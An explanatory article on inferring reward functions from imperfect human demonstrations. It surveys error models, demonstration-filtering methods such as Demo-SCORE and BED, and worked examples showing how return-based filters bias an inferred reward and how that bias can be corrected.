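# Learning reward functions from imperfect human demonstrations: should failed attempts be discarded?

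## What is learned from demonstrations, and what counts as a failed one?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a robot or computer program learns a behaviour from recorded examples of someone performing it. Each recording, called a demonstration, shows a person's attempt at a task, which the learner uses as evidence of what the person wants. The approach exists because people can often do tasks that they cannot program. In an early success in 1988, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, with a single hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

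Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into two branches. In behavioural cloning, the learner copies the demonstrated actions. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers what the person was trying to achieve and then plans its own way to achieve it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a driver crossing a city. A cloned policy turns right where the driver turned right, but it has no action to copy at a junction the driver never visited. An IRL learner might instead infer that the driver favours fast roads with few stop signs, and it can use that preference to choose a route anywhere.

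People make mistakes when they demonstrate, and practitioners commonly discard the worst attempts before training. For IRL in particular, a mistake can be evidence about the goal, so it isn't obvious that they should discard these attempts.

### One robot, one mug

Suppose a person uses a joystick to make a household robot carry a mug from the table to the dishwasher. The state is everything relevant at one moment, here the positions of the robot, the mug, the chairs and the cat. An action is a single command, such as a step forward or opening the gripper. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

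A reward function gives each state or action a number saying how good it is, and the return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory. Let the person's true reward be −1 for every step, +20 for a mug in the rack and −20 for a broken mug. A direct run of eight steps then has a return of 12. A cautious detour of twelve steps has a return of 8. If the mug breaks on the eighth step, the return is −28. (Researchers usually also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a little below one. The sums here leave it out.)

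*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which adds the probability that each action leads to each next state. Because of those probabilities, the value of an action is different from the return of a single attempt. The value, written Q(s, a), is the average return expected after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

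### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is large, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy.

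The most awkward reward that fits a demonstration is the one that is zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one, so it fits any demonstration perfectly but gives the robot no information. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that a reward with the same small value in every state has the same defect.

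Less trivial rewards cause trouble too. Doubling all the numbers leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues define as adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number (zero at the end of the task). Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every attempt from that start. In the kitchen, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the dishwasher. The new reward is 0 for a step towards the dishwasher and −2 for a step away, where the old one was −1 for both. This looks like the reward of someone who dislikes turning back, but every return has risen by 8, and the direct run still beats the detour by 4.

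Skalse and colleagues stress that when two reward functions produce identical expert behaviour, no number of expert demonstrations can distinguish them. This is often harmless, since the learner can pick any candidate for use in the robot's own kitchen if they all lead to the same policy there. The choice matters more when the robot moves to another kitchen, or when someone wants to know what the person actually values. The set of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour is called the feasible reward set, and IRL researchers put much of their work into shrinking it or choosing sensibly within it.

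Which rewards are consistent with a demonstration depends on an assumption about how people act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model, a rule that links a person's reward to the behaviour an observer should expect from them. The simplest rule is that the person acts optimally, but it fails when demonstrations are poor. A reward that makes both the eight-step success and the broken mug optimal must give them the same return, so it cannot favour the success over the broken mug. More generally, Gammelli and colleagues explain that when the demonstrator is imperfect, there may be no informative reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, and an algorithm that requires optimality can return the zero reward.

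### Allowing for error

The common remedy is a model in which people usually do well and sometimes don't. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from noisy GPS records. In their model every trajectory has some probability, and better ones are exponentially more likely:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × return)

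The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the person chooses better trajectories. At β = 0, all trajectories are equally likely, so a demonstration carries no information about the reward. As β goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest return, so in the limit the person acts optimally. In between, how much likelier one trajectory is than another depends on the gap in their returns. With β = 0.1, the direct run is about 1.5 times as likely as the detour (a gap of 4) and about 55 times as likely as the broken mug (a gap of 40).

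Ziebart and colleagues wrote their formula without a β because doubling every reward changes the probabilities exactly as doubling β would. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weak preferences but chooses carefully.

To fit the model, the learner adjusts the reward to make the recorded attempts as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as steps taken and mugs broken, this amounts to feature matching, in which the learner looks for weights that make the model's average total for each feature equal the average in the demonstrations. These averages are called feature expectations. A policy that matches them earns the demonstrator's average return whatever the true weights are, so the learner can perform as well as the person without identifying the person's reward.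 The matched policy also reproduces the demonstrators' failures, so if people broke one mug in ten, it does too.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The model is named for its rule of choosing the most spread-out distribution that matches the features, because any other would add preferences that the data don't support. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the same exponential form from a different starting point. They consider an observer who knows only that a person's expected reward is a fixed margin below the best. The exponential form describes that person with the fewest further assumptions, and each margin corresponds to exactly one β.

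The model also has a version for single decisions:

P(action in a state) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular model of random error in reward inference. It is easy to confuse with the trajectory version, but the two can assign different probabilities to the same person's choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver first picks between two roads at A with even odds, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal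 entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. It also models behavior action by action, but the values it uses already account for randomness in the person's later actions.

All of these models treat human error as noise, which is an incomplete account of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) warns that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. Someone still learning to use the joystick misjudges what their actions are worth, but their estimates improve. A model with a fixed β describes someone who keeps making the same sort of error at the same rate.

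### Five ways to get a poor demonstration

A suboptimal demonstration, such as the twelve-step detour, has a lower return than the best available behaviour. A failed demonstration, such as the broken mug, is a suboptimal one that does not achieve the task at all.

*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) collected 40 demonstrations from 40 people who were not experts at controlling the robot. Thirty-four succeeded and six failed. The successful runs followed a variety of policies, and some were inefficient. Some of the untidiness came from people exploring rather than making steering mistakes. The paper concluded that a perfect demonstration with random noise added is a poor substitute for a human one. The sample is small and covers only one task, but it shows that "noisy" can describe several kinds of imperfection.

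The Boltzmann model describes random slips better than other kinds of error. For example, a person might mean to keep the gripper shut but press the wrong button. Under the model, slips that lose more reward are rarer, and the best action in any state is still the most common, so these errors affect the learned reward less as recordings accumulate.

Collecting more demonstrations doesn't average out a systematic bias, because the person makes the same mistake every time, and a repeated mistake looks very much like a preference. Chan and colleagues simulated a range of biases by altering the Bellman update, the equation that computes the value of a state from the rewards and states that can follow it. In one version, a short-sighted person adds up rewards only a few steps ahead. In another, people overrate their control over chance. The simulation raises each outcome's probability to a power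 n and rescales, so with n = 3, someone whose shortcut works 80% of the time acts as though it worked 98% of the time. They also simulated optimism, loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future steeply and the far future hardly at all.

An attempt can also fail through bad luck after a good choice. Suppose the direct route works 95 times in 100, and in the other five the cat runs under the wheels at the last step. Its expected return is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−28) = 10, compared with a certain 8 for the detour. The person is right to go direct, but one attempt in twenty will still have a return of −28. Ziebart and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each trajectory's probability by the probabilities of the chance events along it, though to keep the computation manageable they assume that chance has only a limited effect on how people behave. The correction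 also requires knowing how often the cat runs under the wheels.

Partial success is harder to classify because it describes how far an attempt got more than why it stopped. A robot that takes a faultless route round the chairs but drops the mug at the dishwasher door still shows a good deal about how to cross a kitchen. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, identify this as a central difficulty in using failures. The failure label applies to the whole attempt, so the learner can't tell whether everything in it was wrong or only a single feature.

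Finally, people sometimes fail on purpose. Shiarlis and colleagues note that showing failure is sometimes easier than showing success, since someone with no special skill can use a safe simulator to produce many kinds of collision for the robot to learn to avoid. More generally, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) observes that people often act to communicate a goal rather than achieve it, for instance by gesturing. If a person smashes a simulated mug as a warning, a learner that mistakes this for a sincere attempt at the task will conclude that the person wants the mug smashed.

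*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites an older list of problems with demonstrations, by Kaiser and colleagues, that includes unnecessary actions, unmotivated actions and specifying the wrong intention. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) covers ambiguous demonstrations and undemonstrated states, which are often gaps in a collection rather than faults in any one attempt. Sorting by cause is more useful for reward inference, because the cause determines what a bad attempt implies about the goal. But Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real people show many kinds of suboptimality at once, including some that no existing model covers.

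The return doesn't show why an attempt failed. If the wrong button, the overrated shortcut, the cat, the fumble at the dishwasher door and the deliberate smash each break the mug on the eighth step, all five attempts have a return of −28. A return filter keeps only demonstrations whose return, score or success label reaches a threshold, so it removes all five. That protects the learner from copying a bias or mistaking a demonstration of what to avoid for one of what to do. It also discards a sensible decision that failed through bad luck, and the seven good steps that came before a fumble on the eighth.

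## Why are poor demonstrations thrown away, and who sets the threshold?

Most robot datasets consist largely of successes. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the data used to train robots that handle objects, dataset builders frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts or give them only a coarse label. This is reasonable, because errors can mislead a learner that infers a reward and degrade a policy that copies the demonstrations. Filtering out bad attempts deals with both problems without anyone having to work out why each attempt failed.

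### When the common choice is the wrong one

Kim and colleagues note that a reward function fitted to make the recorded attempts probable tends to give high reward to what people do often, even when it isn't the best action.

Suppose 100 people carry the mug across the kitchen, and 70 of them take the twelve-step detour because they wrongly believe that the robot won't fit between the chairs. With β = 0.1 and only the two routes to compare, the detour's fitted return must be ln(70/30) ÷ 0.1, or about 8.5, higher than the direct run's. The direct run's true return is actually 4 higher. A filter that drops every run with a return below 10 leaves only the 30 direct runs. A learner that sees only those will at least prefer the right route, although filtering introduces a bias of its own.

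Errors can also be rare but extreme. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) designed an IRL method for data in which most behaviour is close to optimal and a small part is badly wrong. They start from the Boltzmann model of single actions, but instead of using one β for everybody, they give each recorded action its own reliability from 0 to 1. A reliability of 0 works like β = 0, so the algorithm learns nothing from that action. The algorithm alternates between finding the reward that best explains the actions currently rated reliable and re-estimating each action's reliability given that reward. A prior pulls most reliabilities towards 1 but lets a few fall close to 0. This is a weighting scheme, but it effectively filters out the worst actions.

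Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids where they knew the true reward and one trajectory in ten was close to random. It recovered the reward more accurately than a standard method that treated every action as reliable. They then tested it on taxi routes in Shenzhen, where about a tenth of the training trajectories came from empty taxis or from drivers who were apparently taking detours. It predicted the routes of taxis with passengers better than competing methods did. Nobody knows how the drivers actually value each road, so this second test checks the predictions but not the learned reward.

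The empty taxis are a good argument for filtering. Their drivers were looking for passengers, not making mistakes, so their routes are evidence about a different goal, and it makes sense to leave them out when learning how people get across Shenzhen.

But this approach depends on errors being rare. In the kitchen where 70 of 100 people took the detour, the algorithm's first estimate would favour the detour, and the 30 who chose better would probably look unreliable.

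### A threshold needs a reward

Filtering demonstrations by return is circular when the goal is to learn a reward function, because computing a return requires one. The cutoff at 10 in the kitchen example relied on knowing that the penalty was 1 per step and 20 for a broken mug. A designer could guess these penalties, but a bad guess would make the filter unreliable. If the designer scored attempts by time alone, the attempt that broke the mug would tie with the direct run at eight steps, and both would score higher than the careful detour. The filter could then keep the failed attempt and drop the detour, which succeeded.

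In practice, people replace the return with something they can observe. Each substitute brings in an assumption about what the demonstrator wanted.

A success label records whether the task ended as it should. Filtering demonstrations by this label assumes that only the final outcome matters, so it keeps a run in which the robot scrapes chairs on the way to the dishwasher. That assumption is safer when the outcome is most of what matters. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), on training AI models to reason about images, keeps expert-generated reasoning only if it ends in the correct answer. It argues that training on failed reasoning would work against the reward for correct answers. The model still learns from its own failed attempts.

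Computer games and simulators keep a running score, which can serve as the return for each demonstration. But anyone who trusts the score as a reward can give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with no need to infer a reward from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is more useful when the score may differ from what the player wants. A player who would rather explore the map than collect points will score badly even when they do what they intend, and a filter based on score would discard their demonstrations.

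Human ratings can reflect more than the outcome, but they take time and depend on the rater sharing the demonstrator's goal and being able to recognise a good attempt. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) built robomimic, an influential benchmark for testing rated data, from the recordings of six people who steered robot arms remotely. They sorted the operators by experience into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse", and each operator recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Every demonstration gets its operator's grade, so a novice's best attempt still counts as "worse".

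Plain behavioural cloning did much better when it learned from skilled operators. On a task of moving a can between bins, policies trained on the better operators' demonstrations succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 57% for those trained on the worse operators'. On the harder task of fitting a square nut over a rod, the success rates were 59% and 22%. Adding the worse operators' 100 demonstrations to the better operators' 100 lowered success to 76% on the can and 47% on the nut, so this algorithm would have done better on these tasks if the worse half of the data had been discarded.

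Adding poorer demonstrations didn't hurt every algorithm. Mandlekar and colleagues also tried BC-RNN, a version of behavioural cloning that keeps a memory of recent observations. Its success on the nut task rose from 66% to 73% when they added the worse operators' data. Adding the okay operators' data instead gave 74%, so the lower grade made almost no difference. One likely reason is that clumsy operators get into more situations that they then have to get out of. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* similarly notes that a policy trained mainly on successes gets little guidance on how to recover when something goes wrong.

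These operators were inefficient, but they generally finished the task. To study outright failures, Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that tossed it outside. They expected offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded actions and rewards without further trials, to distinguish the two. Two standard offline algorithms reached success rates of only 45% and 6%, while BC-RNN, which simply imitated both kinds of demonstration, reached 70%. A hybrid method did best, at 75%. Labelling the failures was not enough for most of these algorithms to use them well.

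### Demo-SCORE: a cut based on the robot's own attempts

Some weaknesses in a demonstration are hard for a human rater to see because they only appear when a robot tries to copy it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the robot's attempts to find them. Their method, Demo-SCORE, starts from demonstrations that all succeeded, on the assumption that someone has already thrown out the failures. It works in four steps:

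1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
2. Let each saved copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict whether a moment comes from a successful attempt, usually from the robot's own position. Do this separately for every saved copy except the last, and keep the classifier that does best on the last copy's attempts.
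4. Average the classifier's predictions over each human demonstration. Keep the demonstration if this score is higher than the classifier's average on the attempts it was trained on, and train a new policy on what remains.

Nobody has to choose the threshold by hand. A classifier trained like this should predict success about as often as success occurs, so the threshold should be near the first policy's success rate. A demonstration that passes with a weak first policy might therefore fail with a strong one.

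Chen and colleagues tested Demo-SCORE on the nut task with six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. Filtering raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%, while keeping all the demonstrations and adding the robot's successful attempts to the training data gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 trials per policy. In a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, success rose from 0% to 20%.

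The method needed only ten attempts from each saved copy to reach 92% success on the nut task. The check against a later copy matters more than the number of attempts, because without it the classifier learned quirks of one copy's behaviour and average success was 88.5%.

Demo-SCORE tended to remove demonstrations of picking up a strawberry that approached from above, and it removed demonstrations of picking up a marker pen that gripped the edge of the cap. These demonstrations had succeeded, but the robot was bad at copying them, which is a sensible reason to remove them from a policy's training data. That reason has little to do with what the person wanted, and a reward learner given only the remaining demonstrations might infer that people dislike reaching for strawberries from above.

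Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can narrow the range of situations a policy is trained on. They recommend it for the last stage of training, not for pre-training on broad data. The filter also works poorly if the first policy never succeeds, since the classifier has no successes to learn from. For the jellybean task, they avoided this problem by scoring each stage separately.

Other methods rank demonstrations by their estimated influence on the finished policy. One of these, Cupid, appears in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which warns that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality can produce worse policies than choosing them at random. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence, and reports success rates up to 23.2% higher on robomimic and up to 30.0% higher on real robots than filters based on state and action features.

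### Demonstrations from people new to robots

Filtering has its best case when the demonstrators are beginners. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, recruited 15 people who had never used a robot and had them steer one by tilting a phone. The resulting dataset, Layman V1.0, has 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks, three simulated and two on a real robot arm. (An expert contributed some clean recordings and some deliberate failures for comparison.)

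Sojib and Begum then replaced a fifth of a clean training set with the beginners' mistakes and trained BC-RNN on the result. They separately tested clumsy attempts that eventually succeeded and attempts that failed. The last column of the table gives the success rate after automatic filtering intended to remove the failures.

| Task | Clean data | With clumsy successes | With failures | With failures, after filtering |
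|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99% | 73% | 71% | 90% |
| Move a can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 67% |
| Fit a square nut | 57% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The clumsy successes did about as much damage as the failures. In one, the user knocked the spoon holder out of place but still got the spoon into the cup. A filter based on success labels would have kept all the clumsy successes. The last column also suggests that the bad demonstrations caused the harm, rather than the loss of the good ones they replaced, because the filter removed the bad ones without adding anything back.

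The filter is called BED, for Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery. It trains a policy and, at the same time, gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. In its basic form it minimises

Σ (weight of a demonstration × its average squared copying error)

while holding the sum of the weights at a fixed share, m, of the number of demonstrations. A demonstration that is hard to copy alongside the others gets a low weight. A further term penalises demonstrations whose path strays from the weighted average path. At the end, BED rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and discards the zeros.

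The designer chooses m. Sojib and Begum set it to 0.8 in their main tests, which happened to be the true share of correct demonstrations. They also tried the can task without m, and BED still did well. Out of 150 demonstrations, it kept at most five bad ones and discarded two or three good ones.

BED is worse at filtering out errors that look competent. With m at 0.8, it let through only 4 of the 30 failed can demonstrations by beginners, but 13 of 30 in which an expert moved efficiently and then deliberately threw the can away. The method assumes that correct demonstrations are in the majority and resemble each other, so it would fail with a group of beginners who share a bad habit. Zheng and colleagues made much the same assumption about taxi drivers.

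Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, themselves doubt that the majority is safe to rely on with beginners. Their newer filter ranks demonstrations by the power in the frequency spectrum of the robot hand's movement, on the theory that shaky control adds high frequencies. It ignores whether the task succeeded. (As they define it, total power also tends to grow with the length of the recording, so the filter may be catching slow attempts as much as shaky ones.)

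Their experiments help show when filtering is worthwhile. On the robomimic data, unfiltered policies already succeeded 87% to 97% of the time, and removing the worst half according to the human grades changed this by at most nine percentage points. On a newer set of beginners' recordings, the same cut raised success from 31% to 71% on the can and from 44% to 73% on the nut. Those policies received the objects' positions directly. Policies that used camera images still did poorly after the cut, succeeding 27% and 29% of the time.

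With object positions supplied, ranking by spectrum did even better than the human grades, at 86% and 79%. Cupid did worse than no filter, at 21% and 27%. A simple measure of movement therefore beat both human judgement and a method designed to improve on simple measures, which complicates the search for a standard threshold. All three filters removed half the data, so the differences between their results come from which demonstrations they removed.

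Sojib and colleagues also tested their filter with five older adults at a retirement facility, who taught a robot arm to open a microwave. The participants recorded 92 demonstrations in total, and the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, separately for each person. Dropping 40% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. The sample is tiny, with 20 trials per policy, but the setting is close to the one in which a household robot would have to learn.

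### Data for a policy and data for a reward

Almost all of this evidence measures how often a policy trained to copy demonstrations succeeds. Such a policy repeats the errors in its data, so people have good reason to keep them out. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) describes the problem as one of mixed distributions, because people act differently in failed and successful attempts, and training on both together can make learning unstable.

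A reward function has to do more than a policy. The robot's planner may consider a shortcut that no demonstrator took, or one that ends with a mug on the floor, and the reward function must score each sensibly. That means scoring good behaviour correctly and also reflecting how bad each error is. The success rate of a cloned policy can't show whether a filter makes these scores more accurate. Zheng and colleagues did compare the inferred reward with the true one, but their simulated errors were rare and close to random, which is the easiest case for a filter.

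In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross cluttered rooms using 200,000 recorded steps, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision. One part of their algorithm estimates the value of each action, and another, the policy, chooses actions. To test the effect of separating these two uses of data, they trained the value estimate on both kinds of run but had the policy copy only the successful ones.

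In simulation, the robot collided in 10.9% of trials, compared with 12.3% when Wang and colleagues left out the collision data and 14.8% when they mixed it into everything. This order fits the idea that failures are useful for judging actions and harmful as examples to copy, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The recordings also came from a trained policy, not from people, and Wang and colleagues wrote the reward themselves, including the penalty for collisions. They therefore tested using failures to estimate values under a known reward, which is easier than inferring the reward from failures.

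Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards from behaviour that any success filter would have deleted. In their pick-and-place test, the demonstrator never picked up or placed anything, but only reached towards the goal, which showed clearly enough where the object was supposed to go. They trained a network to predict rewards from behaviour, then trained a robot on the predicted rewards. The robot scored 0.822 on a measure of how close it came to the goal, compared with 0.903 for a robot trained on the true reward. Every imitation method they tried on the same gestures scored zero or below.

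Some builders of reward datasets now collect failures on purpose. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a dataset for training models that score robot behaviour, contains 124,354 trajectories, of which 85,969 are failures.

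## What does a return filter do to the inferred reward?

A return filter selects attempts by their outcomes, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from people's choices. Good choices don't always lead to good outcomes, so a filter can change how often each choice appears in the data. An IRL method that doesn't correct for this will attribute the change to people's preferences.

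### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two actions. The safe action scores 1 every time. The risky action scores 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the safe action. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, they pick the safe action 73% of the time. We would then expect 1,000 attempts to include about 731 safe runs, 13 risky wins and 256 risky losses.

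A learner that knows β can recover the difference in value from these counts, because under the Boltzmann model that difference equals the log odds divided by β. With all the attempts, this gives ln(731/269) ÷ 2, or 0.5, which is correct. The table shows the results of applying the same formula to filtered data.

| | All attempts | Returns of 1 or more | Returns of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs | 731 | 731 | 0 |
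| Risky wins | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Risky losses | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred advantage of the safe action | 0.5 | 2.0 | negative, with no lower limit |

A threshold of 1 removes only the risky losses, but it makes the safe action's lead over the risky one look four times as large as it is. With a threshold of 5, the person appears to choose the risky action every time, so the risky action ranks above the safe one.

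The size of the error depends on each action's pass rate, meaning the probability that an attempt using that action gets through the filter:

inferred advantage = true advantage + ln(safe pass rate ÷ risky pass rate) ÷ β

At a threshold of 1, the pass rates are 1 and 0.05, so with β = 2 the error is ln(20) ÷ 2, or about 1.5. Collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The error is larger for careless people, who have a lower β. At β = 0.5, it would be about 6.

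The inferred reward of an outcome can be further off than the inferred value of an action. Suppose the learner knows the odds of winning and knows that a safe run earns 1 and a loss earns 0, but must infer the reward for the prize. If the safe action has an inferred advantage of 2.0, the risky action has an inferred value of −1. Only one risky attempt in 20 wins, so the learner infers a reward of −20 for the prize. The true reward is 10, but the learner concludes that the person wants to avoid the prize they were trying to win.

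### Correcting for the filter

The learner can allow for the filter by changing the probability it fits. Instead of asking how likely each kept attempt was, it asks how likely the attempt was given that it passed:

P(trajectory | kept) = P(trajectory) ÷ P(an attempt passes the filter)

This fraction's denominator depends on the reward, because the reward affects what people choose and therefore how often their runs pass the filter. Let p be the probability of choosing the safe action. With a threshold of 1, the share of safe runs among the kept ones should be p ÷ (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)). Setting this equal to the observed share gives p ≈ 0.73, and the inferred advantage returns to 0.5.

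The corrected estimate is much less precise than one from the full data, because it depends heavily on the 13 risky wins. Its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is about 0.14, compared with 0.036 for all 1,000 attempts. About 67 unfiltered attempts would give an equally precise estimate. By deleting a quarter of the recordings, the filter removed over nine tenths of the information about how the two actions compare.

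With a threshold of 5, the correction gives no information about the reward. No safe run can pass the filter, so the kept runs must all be risky wins whatever the person prefers, and every reward function predicts them equally well.

It would help to know how many attempts the filter removed. If 13 attempts in 1,000 passed, and a risky attempt wins one time in 20, the person must have made about 260 risky attempts. That gives an advantage of about 0.52 for the safe action. The estimate is rough (one standard error either way runs from about 0.35 to 0.73), but it has the right sign and requires only a count of the deleted recordings.

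*Arrive and Survive* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning in tasks that end as soon as the robot fails. The learner estimates which goals an action leads to by comparing recorded futures. A failed attempt has no recorded future after the failure, so risky actions look better than they are. The paper's correction restores the missing probability using only a one-bit failure signal. It improves survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks.

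Correcting a reward learner also requires the pass rates. The learner can't estimate these from the kept runs alone, because every risky run that survives the filter is a win, so it also needs the selection rule. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) treats demonstrations as attempts that met the demonstrator's own standard of what is acceptable. That standard is unknown and may change as the person improves or gets tired. If people re-record attempts they aren't happy with, they have applied an undocumented filter.

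Missing data is easier to handle when its cause is unrelated to the outcome. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) compute the probability of a trajectory with pieces missing, such as a drive recorded with an intermittent GPS signal. Their method fills gaps inside recorded trajectories, so it would not recover attempts that a return filter removes entirely.

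### A better policy from worse evidence

The same filter can improve a policy while distorting the inferred reward. In the safe-or-risky example, the person's average return is 0.87. A policy that copies only the runs scoring 1 or more picks the safe action 98% of the time and averages 0.99. If the threshold rises to 5, the policy always picks the risky action and averages 0.5.

Russo (2026) explains why a filter can help in this way in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Copying only successful attempts multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Russo proves that this can't make the policy worse, as long as the success label matches the real objective and the learner copies the successes exactly. If the actions barely differ in how often they succeed, the policy hardly changes. For example, if two equally common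 actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, copying only the successes raises the success rate from 50% to just 50.005%.

When an objective has many possible scores, a label can match it if the filter keeps each attempt with probability proportional to its return. In the safe-or-risky example, this filter raises the average return from 0.87 to 0.92 and the inferred advantage of the safe action from 0.5 to 0.85. Russo shows that, for a matching label, the relative improvement in each state exactly equals the distance between the old and new policies, measured by χ² divergence. This helps when training a policy, but it is a problem for reward inference because the filter moves the data away from what people chose by exactly as much as it improves the policy.

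A label based on a return threshold may not match the objective. Russo illustrates the risk with 100 actions, one of which reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds single out the reliable action and do better than a label that matches the objective, but very high thresholds favour the volatile actions and make the policy worse.

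Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same problem in Decision Transformers. These networks learn to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation and the return that the attempt went on to achieve. The user then asks for a high return. In one test, the data contained three actions in equal numbers. One always gave a reward of 1, and the other two were gambles. One gamble sometimes returned 1 but averaged −2.5, and it accounted for a third of the attempts that returned 1. A policy that copies the actions in those attempts averages −0.17, however much data it has.

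Paster and colleagues point out that the gamble always pays off in the selected attempts, which is impossible in the real environment. Their method, ESPER, groups attempts independently of how chance events turned out, then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average. In the safe-or-risky example, the safe attempts would average 1 and the risky ones 0.5. Any threshold would then keep or drop all the risky attempts together instead of selecting the lucky ones. ESPER raised the average score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling test and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible average on each task is 1.

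Some learners mishandle luck even without a filter. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of small tests for reward and imitation learning. In one of them, RiskyPath, a demonstrator can reach a goal worth 1 by a slow, safe path or take a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The demonstrator always takes the safe path, and the data are unfiltered. Maximum entropy IRL in its original, trajectory-based form still did poorly, while maximum causal entropy IRL did well. The trajectory-based model assumes that a person could choose the lucky outcome of the shortcut without risking the unlucky one.

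RiskyPath tests whether a learner models chance correctly, but a learner can pass it and still infer the wrong reward from filtered demonstrations. In the safe-or-risky example, the learner inferred an advantage of 2.0 even though it used the correct odds.

### Successes at a different goal

The guarantee for copying successes assumes that all the attempts had the same goal. Datasets often mix goals, and some methods take advantage of this by labelling each attempt with whatever it achieved. If someone trying to put a mug in the dishwasher leaves it on the table, the attempt is labelled as a demonstration of putting a mug on the table.

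*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that copying attempts relabelled in this way amounts to two steps. The first averages the behaviour of everyone who passed through a state, whatever they were trying to do. The second raises the probability of actions that tended to produce the desired outcome. The second step never makes the averaged policy worse, but the average may be much worse than the learner's existing policy for reaching that outcome.

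The counterexample has a single decision and two equally common goals that call for different actions. After both steps, the policies get about 13% less reward than the originals. Larger datasets and more powerful networks don't help, and repeating the procedure can make the policies worse. In a small navigation task where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, the method learned a near-optimal policy only for the more common goal.

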